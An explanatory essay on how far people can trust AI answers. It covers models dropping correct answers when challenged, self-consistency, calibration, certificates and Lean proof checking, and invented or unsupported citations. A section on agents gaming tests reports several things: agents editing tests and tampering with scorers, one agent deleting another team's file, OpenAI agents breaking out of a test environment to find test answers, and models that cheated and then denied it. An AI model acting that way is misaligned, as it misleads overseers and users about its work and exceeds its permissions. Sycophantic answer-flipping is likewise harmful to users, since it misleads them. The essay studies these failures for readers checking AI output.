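When Gemini 3 Pro changed its answer after being asked "Are you sure?", its first answer had usually been wrong. It corrected 7 wrong answers and dropped 2 correct ones, so at least seven in nine changes followed a wrong first answer. It was much less informative when the model kept its answer. It kept 167 correct answers and failed to correct 24 wrong ones, so a kept answer had at least an 87% chance of being right, compared with 84.5% for all first answers.

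When challenged, GPT-5.2 dropped 72 of its 133 correct answers and kept the other 61. It corrected only 6 of its 67 wrong answers. The published totals do not separate the remaining 61 into repeated answers and switches to a different wrong answer. If GPT-5.2 repeated most of them, the answers it stood by were more likely to be wrong than its initial answers overall, and a user who did not know this would have mistaken standing firm for a sign that the answer was right. About half of the 61 would have to be switches for standing firm to be neutral.

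Challenging a model's answer can also improve it. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) found that the effect on small open models depended heavily on how long their replies could be. When Qwen3-4B was limited to 96 tokens (short pieces of text), it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers, dropped 8.4% of its right ones and became slightly less accurate. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and dropped 13.6%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points from 66%.

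Lee derives a rule for when a challenge pays. If a is the accuracy of the first answers, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and k the share of right answers that it drops, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

Challenging an assistant raises its accuracy only when its starting accuracy, a, is below c / (c + k). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, that threshold is about 76%. An assistant with the same c and k that started at 90% would fall to about 82%, so a user who challenges a good adviser and accepts its second answer can end up worse off.

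How a model reacts to a challenge also depends on the kind of challenge. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations with eleven recent commercial models about 760,000 times, with and without a line of pushback from the user. On 240 short moral scenarios, some lines stated the opposite opinion and others disputed the answer without offering one. A model's rank for how much opposing opinions moved it had almost no relation to its rank for how much bare disputes did. A fairly confident opposing opinion raised the rate at which GPT-5 mini changed its verdict by 38 percentage points, while a mild dispute raised it by only 5. On arithmetic, one model redid the calculation and corrected itself, while another dropped correct answers without showing any work.

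Including an answer in the question is the least informative way to ask. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026), which also tested small open models, separated the effect of the user's attitude from the effect of any answer the user supplied. Asking again almost never corrected an error. Of 81 answers from one model that remained wrong after the question was repeated once, further repeats corrected two and a fresh conversation corrected none. Supplying the correct answer corrected between 75% and 95%, depending on the wording, but supplying a plausible wrong answer also turned many correct answers into wrong ones. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that naming an answer made models adopt it between 14 and 50 percentage points more often. If the employer asks "Isn't it the usual date?" and the assistant agrees, the assistant is mostly repeating the employer's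 suggestion.

### Asking the same question many times

Because a chatbot's output is partly random, a user can ask the same question repeatedly and see how often the answers match. Engineers call this self-consistency and use the majority answer to improve accuracy. Many also treat the size of the majority as a measure of confidence.

Ding (2026) tested that second use on 265,000 samples in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course put 394 different questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. They asked each question 50 times, with the randomness setting at 1.0, and several people often ran the same question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each person ran one of three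 comparisons: nano against mini, mini with and without an instruction to reason step by step, or mini against the full GPT-4.1.

Agreement was correlated with correctness in every condition, but weakly, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match. The full GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent answers, but its agreement was the least useful signal of correctness. On GPQA, at least 80% of its 50 answers matched in 77% of cases. The majority answer was right in 52% of those cases, compared with 48% overall, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. For mini with step-by-step reasoning, the majority answer was right 72% of the time when agreement was high, compared with 58% overall, a ratio of about 1.9.

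Repeating a question can expose a model's random errors, but not an error it makes nearly every time. If a model gives the same wrong answer on 90% of attempts, 50 attempts will show about 90% agreement, and 5,000 would only give a more precise estimate of that rate. Ding found that repeated runs produced strong agreement on a wrong answer for 28% of the GPQA questions put to GPT-4.1. Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 chose the same one in every order for only 56% of them.

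GPT-4.1 is an old model, and the main study included no models that reason at length before answering. The course runs also did not record the exact model version, though a smaller rerun with a recorded version again showed more agreement from GPT-4.1 than from mini at equal accuracy. Some GPQA questions may have a wrong answer key, which would make the models look worse than they are. In Ding's small check on newer Claude models, with 48 questions asked ten times each, high-agreement answers were wrong 20% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for the larger Claude Opus 4.7. The 48% figure should not be applied to today's systems, but the Claude results give no reason to assume that a larger model's agreement with itself is a more reliable sign of accuracy.

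### Reviewing its own answer

A user can also ask the system to judge an answer it has already given. In one version, researchers ask the model whether its answer is true and measure the probability it assigns to the word "true". Ding tested this on 50 GPQA questions using GPT-4.1 mini. That probability had a rank correlation of 0.19 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.31 for repeated sampling. With so few questions, the differences could be due to chance.

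When a model reviews its answer in the same conversation, the earlier answer biases the review. Huang and Zhang showed this by comparing how often models changed a verdict they could see with how often a fresh answer would have differed from it. On scenarios where a model's own answers varied, models changed a bare verdict about half as often as fresh answers would have differed, and a verdict with a written rationale about 40% as often. On arithmetic, a worked derivation in the conversation could keep a model from changing a wrong answer as well as a right one.

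Combining review with resampling works better. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a test on 4,326 short factual questions in which each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. It gave the first answer if they were and declined to answer if they weren't. The published scores imply that without this procedure, Gemini 3 Pro answered almost every question and was right in about 72% of its answers. With the procedure, it declined about 30% of the questions and was right in about 87% of the rest. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figure rose only from about 55% to 63%. Passing this kind of review is evidence that an answer is right, but more than a third of the answers Claude Opus 4.5 gave after the review were still wrong.

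### How training rewards confident guesses and agreement

The same procedure lowered every model's number of correct answers, because each model withheld some answers that were right. Developers who rank models by accuracy would count that as a step backward. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this way of scoring helps confident errors persist. They compare models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing scores better on average however small p is. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave partial credit.

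"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target t in the question and deducting t / (1 − t) points for each mistake. A correct answer earns 1 point, and "I don't know" earns 0. With a target of 75%, a mistake loses 3 points, so a guess with probability p of being right earns p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 points on average, which is positive only if p is above 75%.

Kalai and colleagues trace the errors themselves to an earlier stage, when a model learns patterns from a huge body of text. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from others. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. A one-off extension of a tax deadline is a similar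 kind of fact, and an assistant that doesn't look it up may give a date just as readily.

Later training can make a system's assurances less reliable. Kalai and colleagues reprint charts of the probabilities that GPT-4 assigned to multiple-choice options. Before reinforcement learning, in which developers reward preferred outputs, the probabilities closely matched how often those options were correct. Afterwards, they matched less well. Part of the reward comes from human raters who compare replies, and from models that learn to predict the raters' choices. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Mrinank Sharma and others showing that both the raters and these models tend to favor agreeable answers over correct ones. In Lee's experiments, OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its replies to a challenge with a concession such as "You're right", but it dropped only about 20% of its correct answers, so users could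 learn very little from a concession about whether it had made a mistake.

### How an outsider can test a confidence figure

A stated confidence can still be trustworthy if someone other than the system has measured how often answers given at that confidence are correct. The tester needs questions with known answers that are unlikely to be in the training text, such as the unpublished questions in *ConfidenceBench*. The tester records each answer with its stated confidence, groups the answers by confidence level, and compares each group's confidence with the share of its answers that are correct. The tester can then calculate an AUROC to check whether correct answers tend to have higher stated confidence than incorrect ones.

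A badly calibrated system's confidence figures can still be useful, because a user can translate them. Khaitan and colleagues' model solved 3 of the 8 conjectures it had rated between 80% and 89%. If that rate held over a few hundred problems, a mathematician could read "80-something percent" as "a bit over one in three".

Testing a system on more questions gives a more precise estimate of how often it is right at a given level of confidence. If it is right on 90 of 100 answers that it rated at 90%, its true success rate on such answers could plausibly be from about 84% to 96%. If it is right on 900 of 1,000, the range narrows to about 88% to 92%.

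A tester can also state the penalty for a mistake, without asking for percentages, and see whether the system declines the questions it is too likely to get wrong. In the 4,326-question study, the four models declined more often as the stated penalty rose. But when the penalty was three or nine points, all four scored below zero without the consistency procedure, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

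The test questions must also resemble the user's own, because overconfidence grows as questions get harder. The employer is unlikely to find calibration figures for questions about recent rule changes before the filing is due.

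## Answers that can be checked directly

Some answers need no calibration figures because the person who receives them can check them directly. If an assistant states that 8,051 is 83 × 97, one multiplication shows whether that is true, however the assistant found the numbers and however sure it sounded. Finding the factors takes more work, since someone who tried dividing 8,051 by each prime number in turn would fail 22 times before reaching 83.

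How easy an answer is to check depends on the exact claim. Suppose an assistant proposes a 180-kilometer round trip through 30 towns. Anyone can confirm the length by adding up the distances. If the assistant also claims that no shorter trip exists, that sum can't confirm it, and there are more than 10^30 possible round trips to compare.

Even a claim that no better answer exists can have a short proof. Suppose the employer must hire at least ten vehicles, at least four of them vans, when a car costs 30 a day and a van 40. The assistant suggests six cars and four vans, for 340 a day. Any ten vehicles cost at least 300, and each of the four required vans adds 10, so the minimum is 340. The employer can check this without comparing other combinations.

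### Certificates

An ordinary program returns only an answer, which the user has to trust. Computer scientists have also designed certifying algorithms, which return both an answer and a certificate, extra output that proves the answer is correct for that input. A separate and usually much simpler program, the checker, reads the input, the answer and the certificate, and accepts the answer only if the proof holds.

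Mehlhorn, in *Certifying Algorithms*, dates the name to a 2003 paper that he wrote with Kratsch, McConnell and Spinrad, but traces the idea to much older methods. One is an extended form of Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, meaning the largest whole number that divides both. For 1071 and 462, it returns 21, along with the multipliers 7 and −3. The check has three steps:

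1. Confirm that 21 divides both numbers: 1071 = 51 × 21 and 462 = 22 × 21.
2. Confirm that the multipliers give 21: 7 × 462 − 3 × 1071 = 3234 − 3213 = 21.
3. Note that any number that divides both 1071 and 462 must also divide 7 × 462 − 3 × 1071, which is 21. No common divisor can therefore be larger than 21.

The multipliers come from the algorithm's divisions, though the person checking doesn't need to know how they were found. Dividing 1071 by 462 leaves 147, and dividing 462 by 147 leaves 21, which divides 147 exactly. Working backward gives 21 = 462 − 3 × 147 = 462 − 3 × (1071 − 2 × 462) = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1071.

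The check would catch any wrong answer from a faulty program. If the program returned 42, the first step would fail. If it returned 7, the first step would succeed, but no multipliers could make the second work, because every combination of 1071 and 462 is a multiple of 21. A user who tested only whether the answer divides both numbers would accept 7.

Some yes-or-no questions have certificates for both answers. Mehlhorn's example is whether two colors are enough to color a network so that no two linked points have the same color. Similarly, a host might ask whether two tables are enough to separate every pair of guests who have quarreled. The certificate for a yes is a seating plan, and the certificate for a no is a ring of an odd number of guests, each of whom has quarreled with the next, and the last with the first. Guests around the ring would have to alternate between tables, but with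 an odd number, the last would sit at the same table as the first.

A valid certificate is much stronger evidence than any assurance. A wrong answer has no valid certificate, so only mistakes in checking limit the likelihood ratio. If the checker would wrongly pass a bad answer once in 1,000 times, a pass multiplies the odds that the answer is right by about 1,000. A failed check is less decisive, because the assistant may have given the right answer with a faulty certificate.

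Users also don't need to see inside the adviser to check a certificate, so for questions that have certificates, it does not matter that an AI system is opaque. Mehlhorn points out that a company could keep its program secret and publish only the checker. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues add in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* that users have to trust only the checker, which is often simple enough for existing tools to prove correct.

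### How a proof assistant moves trust

A proof assistant extends this idea to mathematical arguments of any length. The most widely used is Lean, a programming language for definitions, statements and proofs. Checking a theorem in Lean works as follows:

1. Someone writes the theorem as a precise statement, with a definition for every term in it.
2. The author, who may be a person or an AI system, builds a proof, usually with small programs called tactics that search for steps.
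3. Lean turns the result into a complete record in which a rule justifies every step.
4. A small program called the kernel goes through the record and accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and theorems it has already accepted.

To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the record would write the numbers as 2j and 2k, give j + k as half their sum, and cite the rule of algebra by which 2j + 2k = 2(j + k). The kernel would confirm that the rule applies. If a tactic made a mistake, the kernel would reject the record, so nobody has to trust the tactics or the author. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes the goal as concentrating trust in code and rules small enough to inspect, since no design can eliminate the need for trust.

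How much checking a proof needs depends on who wrote it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to deceive, and sets out four levels of checking:

| Check | What it catches | What the reader still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | Gaps in this theorem's own proof | The imported libraries and their axioms |
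| A list of the axioms used | Gaps and extra assumptions in anything the theorem depends on | The honesty of the libraries' authors |
| A second pass of the stored proofs through the kernel | Theorems that someone added without the kernel's approval | That nobody forged the stored files or changed what the statement means |
| A comparator that runs several kernels | Altered statements, malicious code and bugs in any one kernel | Lean's logic, the comparator and the reader's own copy of the statement |

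*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, shows why the first level isn't enough. It presents a bogus proof, complete with check marks, that exploits a mismatch in how Lean extracts part of a string of text. By Lean's logical definition, a certain piece is empty, but the compiled code returns the whole string. The "proof" combines the two results into a contradiction, from which anything follows. The kernel was not at fault, and listing the axioms exposes the trick, because the list includes an extra one that makes Lean trust compiled code.

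### Two very long proofs

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in June 1993. About two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took Wiles about a year to fix. The published proof was 129 pages long.

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a version of this proof that Lean could check. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, they produced 13 million lines in 11 days, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a comparator confirmed that it proves the theorem as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main community library. A reader who trusts the checking programs doesn't have to read the proof to accept it.

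Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a separate effort to formalize the theorem, tried to check the proof on his own computer and quickly ran out of memory. He describes this in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled. To look for cheating, he also had an AI agent pick out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and inspected the roughly 100 lines it returned, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

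Buzzard had already put the probability that Wiles's proof is correct at 99.9%, so the check could add little to his confidence in the theorem. Such checks are more useful for results that no expert has examined.

Computer-checked proofs can also be valuable for old results that few people have read in full. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a version checked in Lean, which its AI agents had written in 24 days under staff direction. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the work exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were more significant.

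The most substantial problem was in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report finding the problem and using a different argument. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Mathematicians were therefore right to believe the theorem, even though part of the support for it was faulty. A reader who finds an error in an assistant's reasoning should likewise be less confident in the conclusion without assuming that it is false.

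### The elliptic-curve seeds

Direct checking also works for some historical questions. Elliptic-curve cryptography protects much of the web. In 2000, the US standards agency NIST published a set of curves for it, each derived from a long number called a seed. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation. Some people suspected that the NSA had tried many seeds until it found a curve it could secretly break. The best available account was that Jerry Solinas, who worked at the NSA, had made the seeds from a joke phrase along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

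In October 2026, an Anthropic employee asked an internal version of Claude the question without mentioning the joke phrase. Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that Claude solved it in under 30 minutes. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started from a computer's clock.

Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had offered a reward for the answer, wrote his own program to test it. He published the results in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026). Anyone who can program can repeat the test for the curve P-256 by starting the generator with the clock reading for 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997, and cutting its output into 20-byte strings. The 1,842nd string is the published seed.

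Chance can't plausibly explain the match. There are 2^160 possible 20-byte strings, or about 10^48. A search that tried 10,000 strings for every second of 1997 and 1998 would cover fewer than 10^12 of them, so the probability of matching a given seed by chance would be less than 1 in 10^36. The same method also produces the seeds of the other four curves in Valsorda's list. Readers don't have to judge whether Claude or the old story is the more reliable source, because only Claude's answer regenerates the seeds.

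The match shows where the seeds came from, but it does not by itself show that the curves are safe. Valsorda estimates that an agency free to choose any second in those two years, and any of the first 16 usable candidates, would have had about 2^30 options, far fewer than the roughly 2^70 needed for the attack that worried some cryptographers. The method also yields roughly twice as many usable seeds as NIST published, which remains unexplained.

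### When the check is of the wrong statement

The proof assistant Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

That slip would do little harm, because Lean would not accept a proof of a false statement. A statement that is true but easier to prove than the intended one is more dangerous, because its proof will pass. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports on Xena that in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and notes that OpenAI never claimed it did. In one paper, OpenAI claims to prove a conjecture from 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean code is a corollary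 from the same paper. A reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

Long definitions make this harder to spot. Axiom's statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the most intricate ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof does help rule out one kind of mistake, because if a definition had wrongly left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and would have no proof. But a definition that let too much onto the list would make the theorem weaker, and a proof could still pass.

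*Adversarial inputs* warns that someone who wants to deceive can write a logically sound file that still fools its human reader, for example by redefining a basic term where no referee will look. The comparator guards against this by having the reader supply the statement to be proved, so that the proof's author can't alter it.

### When the test is too weak

Most everyday checks can miss a wrong answer. Casting out nines, an old check for multiplication, involves adding up the digits of each number repeatedly until one digit remains. For 347 × 28 = 9,716, the digits of 347 reduce to 5 and those of 28 to 1. Their product is 5, and 9,716 also reduces to 5, so the answer passes.

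A correct answer always passes this test, while a randomly chosen wrong one passes about one time in nine, so the likelihood ratio is about 9. But a test's value depends on how likely it is to catch the errors the source actually makes. The wrong answer 9,176 also passes, because swapping digits does not change their sum. If swapped digits are the most likely mistake, the ratio is much lower than 9.

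Software has the same problem even when it comes with a proof. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an attack that fed large amounts of malformed input to a data-compression program its makers had verified in Lean. The attack found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered (quoted in jmason.ie, 2026). One let an attacker make the program unusable, and nobody had written a requirement that ruled this out. The other was in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proofs had assumed to be correct.

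### When an agent games the test

AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, can look for ways to pass a test without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, an agent asked to make a program pass its tests might edit the tests.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing its own measurements. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

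| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the figures for the Claude models and Grok. It also describes a more serious case from July 2026, in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to find the answers to a cybersecurity test.

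Differences this large change how likely it is that a passed test reflects honest work. Suppose that an agent always passes when it cheats and passes 70% of the time when it works honestly. In 1,000 runs, an agent that cheats 0.8% of the time would pass 702 times, and 694 of those passes, or 99%, would come from honest work. An agent that cheats 62.8% of the time would pass 888 times, but only 260 of those passes, or 29%, would come from honest work. Someone who compared only the pass rates would choose the agent that cheats more. The real shares depend on how many shortcuts are available in a user's own tasks, which may be more or fewer than in Gray Swan's scenarios.

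Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. It is safer to keep the test where the agent cannot change it and to check the agent's actions as well as the result.

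### Checking ordinary advice

People can use the same methods on everyday answers, with nothing more than a calculator or a spreadsheet.

1. Recalculate. Do the sum with a separate tool, because asking the assistant to repeat it may repeat the mistake. A rough estimate is enough to catch a misplaced decimal point.

2. Substitute the answer back into the problem. Suppose an assistant says that a loan of 20,000 at 6% a year, charged monthly, takes 36 payments of 608.44 to repay. The employer doesn't need the formula for loan payments. A spreadsheet can add 0.5% interest to the balance each month and subtract 608.44, and after 36 months the balance should be almost zero. If the assistant had said 590, about 725 would still be owing.

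3. Run the method on a known case. If the assistant writes a payroll formula, the employer can apply it to a month whose correct total is already known. One ordinary month is a weak test, so it helps to add awkward cases, such as an employee who left halfway through the month. The employer should choose these cases and not give the assistant the expected totals, since it could otherwise fit the formula to them.

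4. Ask for the answer in a form that can be checked. "Three invoices are unpaid" is hard to verify, but a list of their numbers takes a minute to compare with the bank statement. A meeting time is easier to check if it comes with each person's free hours. Some mathematicians now do much the same in print. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes papers that pair a proof for human readers with one that Lean can check.

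The last step often checks only part of a claim. The list lets the employer confirm that those three invoices are unpaid, but confirming that every other invoice is paid would mean going through the rest of the ledger.

The filing deadline can't be checked directly in this way. The employer can confirm that a month after January 31 is the end of February and that the late penalty is 5,000 under the published rates, but no calculation can show that the tax authority granted the extra month. The employer has to find that out from the notice. Forecasts can't be checked until the outcome is known, and some advice, such as whether to hire a second bookkeeper, may never have a clear right answer. In these cases, the adviser's track record may be the best evidence.

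## Tracing the sources an answer cites

To check the filing deadline, the employer can trace the assistant's claim back to its source by asking up to five questions, roughly in this order:

1. Does the source exist? Search for its title or reference number on the publisher's own site, because the assistant may have invented the link as well.
2. Does it support the claim? Find the passage and compare it with the assistant's wording.
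3. Does it apply to this case and date? Look for whom it covers, for what period, and whether anything later has changed it.
4. Is it a good source? Find out who published it and whether they are in a position to know.
5. If several sources agree, did they all get the claim from the same place?

Suppose the assistant's citation leads to a real notice on the tax authority's website. The first paragraph moves the yearly filing deadline from January 31 to the end of February, as the assistant said. But the fourth paragraph limits the extension to employers in three districts damaged by floods. The employer's office is in another district, so the deadline is still January 31, and waiting would cost 5,000. Even an employer in a flooded district would need to check the notice's date, since the authority might have issued it for last year's filing.

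The employer could easily stop at the first paragraph and feel that they had checked, because the notice comes from the tax authority, which sets the deadline. Three payroll blogs might also give the later date, but if they all took it from this notice, they would add no further evidence.

### Invented references

A language model that answers from memory can produce a reference as it produces any other text, by combining likely authors, titles and journals. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by asking 13 models released in 2024 and 2025 for references in 40 areas of computer science, which yielded 331,809 usable references. A program searched for each title in bibliographic databases and then on the web, and accepted the reference if it found a title more than 90% similar.

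The automated check rejected 50.3% of the references. The rejection rate was 14.2% for DeepSeek's model, 21.8% for Claude Sonnet 4, 50.9% for GPT-5 and 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan. The researchers also checked 400 accepted and 400 rejected references by hand. All of the accepted references were real, and 392 of the rejected ones were invalid.

Recent references were the least reliable. The program rejected 28% of those dated 2000 and 99% of those dated 2025, as expected, since a model's training text can't include papers published after it was collected. It would also lack a tax notice issued last month. Turning on web search made no consistent difference, but Xu and colleagues warn that the third-party service they used may not have activated the companies' own search tools. Their figures therefore apply better to models answering from memory than to assistants that search.

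Few of these invented citations reach print. Xu and colleagues also examined 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers from eight leading conferences, and found at least one invalid citation in 1.07% of the papers. The rate averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. The total number of invented citations is still large because researchers publish so many papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references across 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025.

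### Real sources that do not support the claim

Assistants that search the web usually cite pages that exist, but the claim is often missing from the page. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on research questions that required searching. A program split each report into claims, matched each claim with its link and opened the page. An AI judge then decided whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. These are the results for five of the models:

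| Model | Link opened | Page on topic | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Someone who opened GPT-5.4's links just to see whether they worked would have found nothing wrong, yet about half of the claims lacked support.

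The support figures may be somewhat too low. The judge counted uncertain cases as failures. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some the source may not have been meant to cover. The researchers reviewed only 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand.

Other audits find many failures, though at lower rates. The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026) reports that Haus Research checked 1,826 citations that the AI search service Perplexity attached to factual claims about technology companies. Of these, 34.7% led to pages that would not open or contained none of the cited figures. Specialized tools do better, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research systems that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated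 17% to 33% of the time.

An answer can cite many sources and still make claims they don't support. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers suggest that models mix up facts when they combine too many pages.

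Sometimes a cited source is real but about the wrong subject. In a test of systems that write literature surveys, *BizSage* (2026) found that InternAgent-1.5 invented only five references, but that about 40% of its real ones came from unrelated fields. Searching for the titles would not have exposed these unrelated references.

### Fabricated authorities in court

Court filings provide the best public record of both kinds of error, because opposing lawyers have a strong motive to look up each other's citations. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about filings that contain AI-generated falsehoods, usually invented cases. It held 690 entries in mid-December 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and 2,334 by November 23, 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking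 hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

New cases in Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin credits better AI tools for most of the decline. The database leaves out errors that nobody noticed and, with a few exceptions, includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone relied on invented material.

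Looking up a citation is not enough, as one case shows. In January 2026, lawyers in Delaware filed a brief revised with an AI tool. According to the judge's letter in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), the opposing lawyers found fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The firm filed a corrected brief the next day that removed quotation marks but left the false statements in place.

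For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that fiduciaries, people legally bound to act for someone else, almost always have a personal financial stake in the organizations they serve. *Perconti* is a real 2002 decision, but it is about the use of company funds for personal benefit, and Will found no such idea in it. Searching for each citation would have exposed the fictitious ones, but finding this error required reading the case. The commentator Markus Brinsa writes in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and that the court ordered him to pay $2,500 but did not penalize the firm.

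### Sources that do not apply, or no longer do

A source can be real and quoted correctly but still not apply. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1980 letter reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics and had no history of addiction. Authors have cited the letter more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. Much opioid addiction begins with use at home, but a 2017 analysis found that fewer than 20% of the citations acknowledged that the letter covered only hospital patients. Like the flood notice, the letter would mislead a reader who checked only that it existed and contained the quoted words.

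Lawyers can look up a decision in a citator, a service that records whether a later court has overturned or weakened it. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that even the strongest models sometimes rely on decisions that courts have set aside. An employer can make a similar check by searching for the notice's reference number with words such as "withdrawn" or "amended", and by comparing the notice with the authority's current list of deadlines.

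Researchers have measured this kind of failure much less than the others, and none of Onweller and colleagues' three scores covers it. The closest measure is in Ouyang and Narechania's *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026). They put 30 questions to nine chat systems in July 2025, collected 1,517 references, and rated each from 1 to 4 on how current, relevant, authoritative, accurate and objective it was. ChatGPT's references averaged 3.39 for how current they were, and Hunyuan's averaged 1.76.

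These ratings are only a rough guide, because one researcher made them and a second agreed to the final scores. Age alone also doesn't determine whether a source is outdated, since a tax law from 1997 may still be in force and a notice from last month may already have been withdrawn.

A respectable publisher does not guarantee a useful source. In the ratings, Qwen's references had the second-highest average for authority, at 3.22, but the lowest for relevance, at 2.03.

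### Lateral reading

If the assistant had cited an unfamiliar payroll website, the employer could use lateral reading to decide whether to believe it. This means leaving the page and searching for what others have written about the site or the organization behind it. Studying only the site itself is less reliable because its owner controls everything on it.

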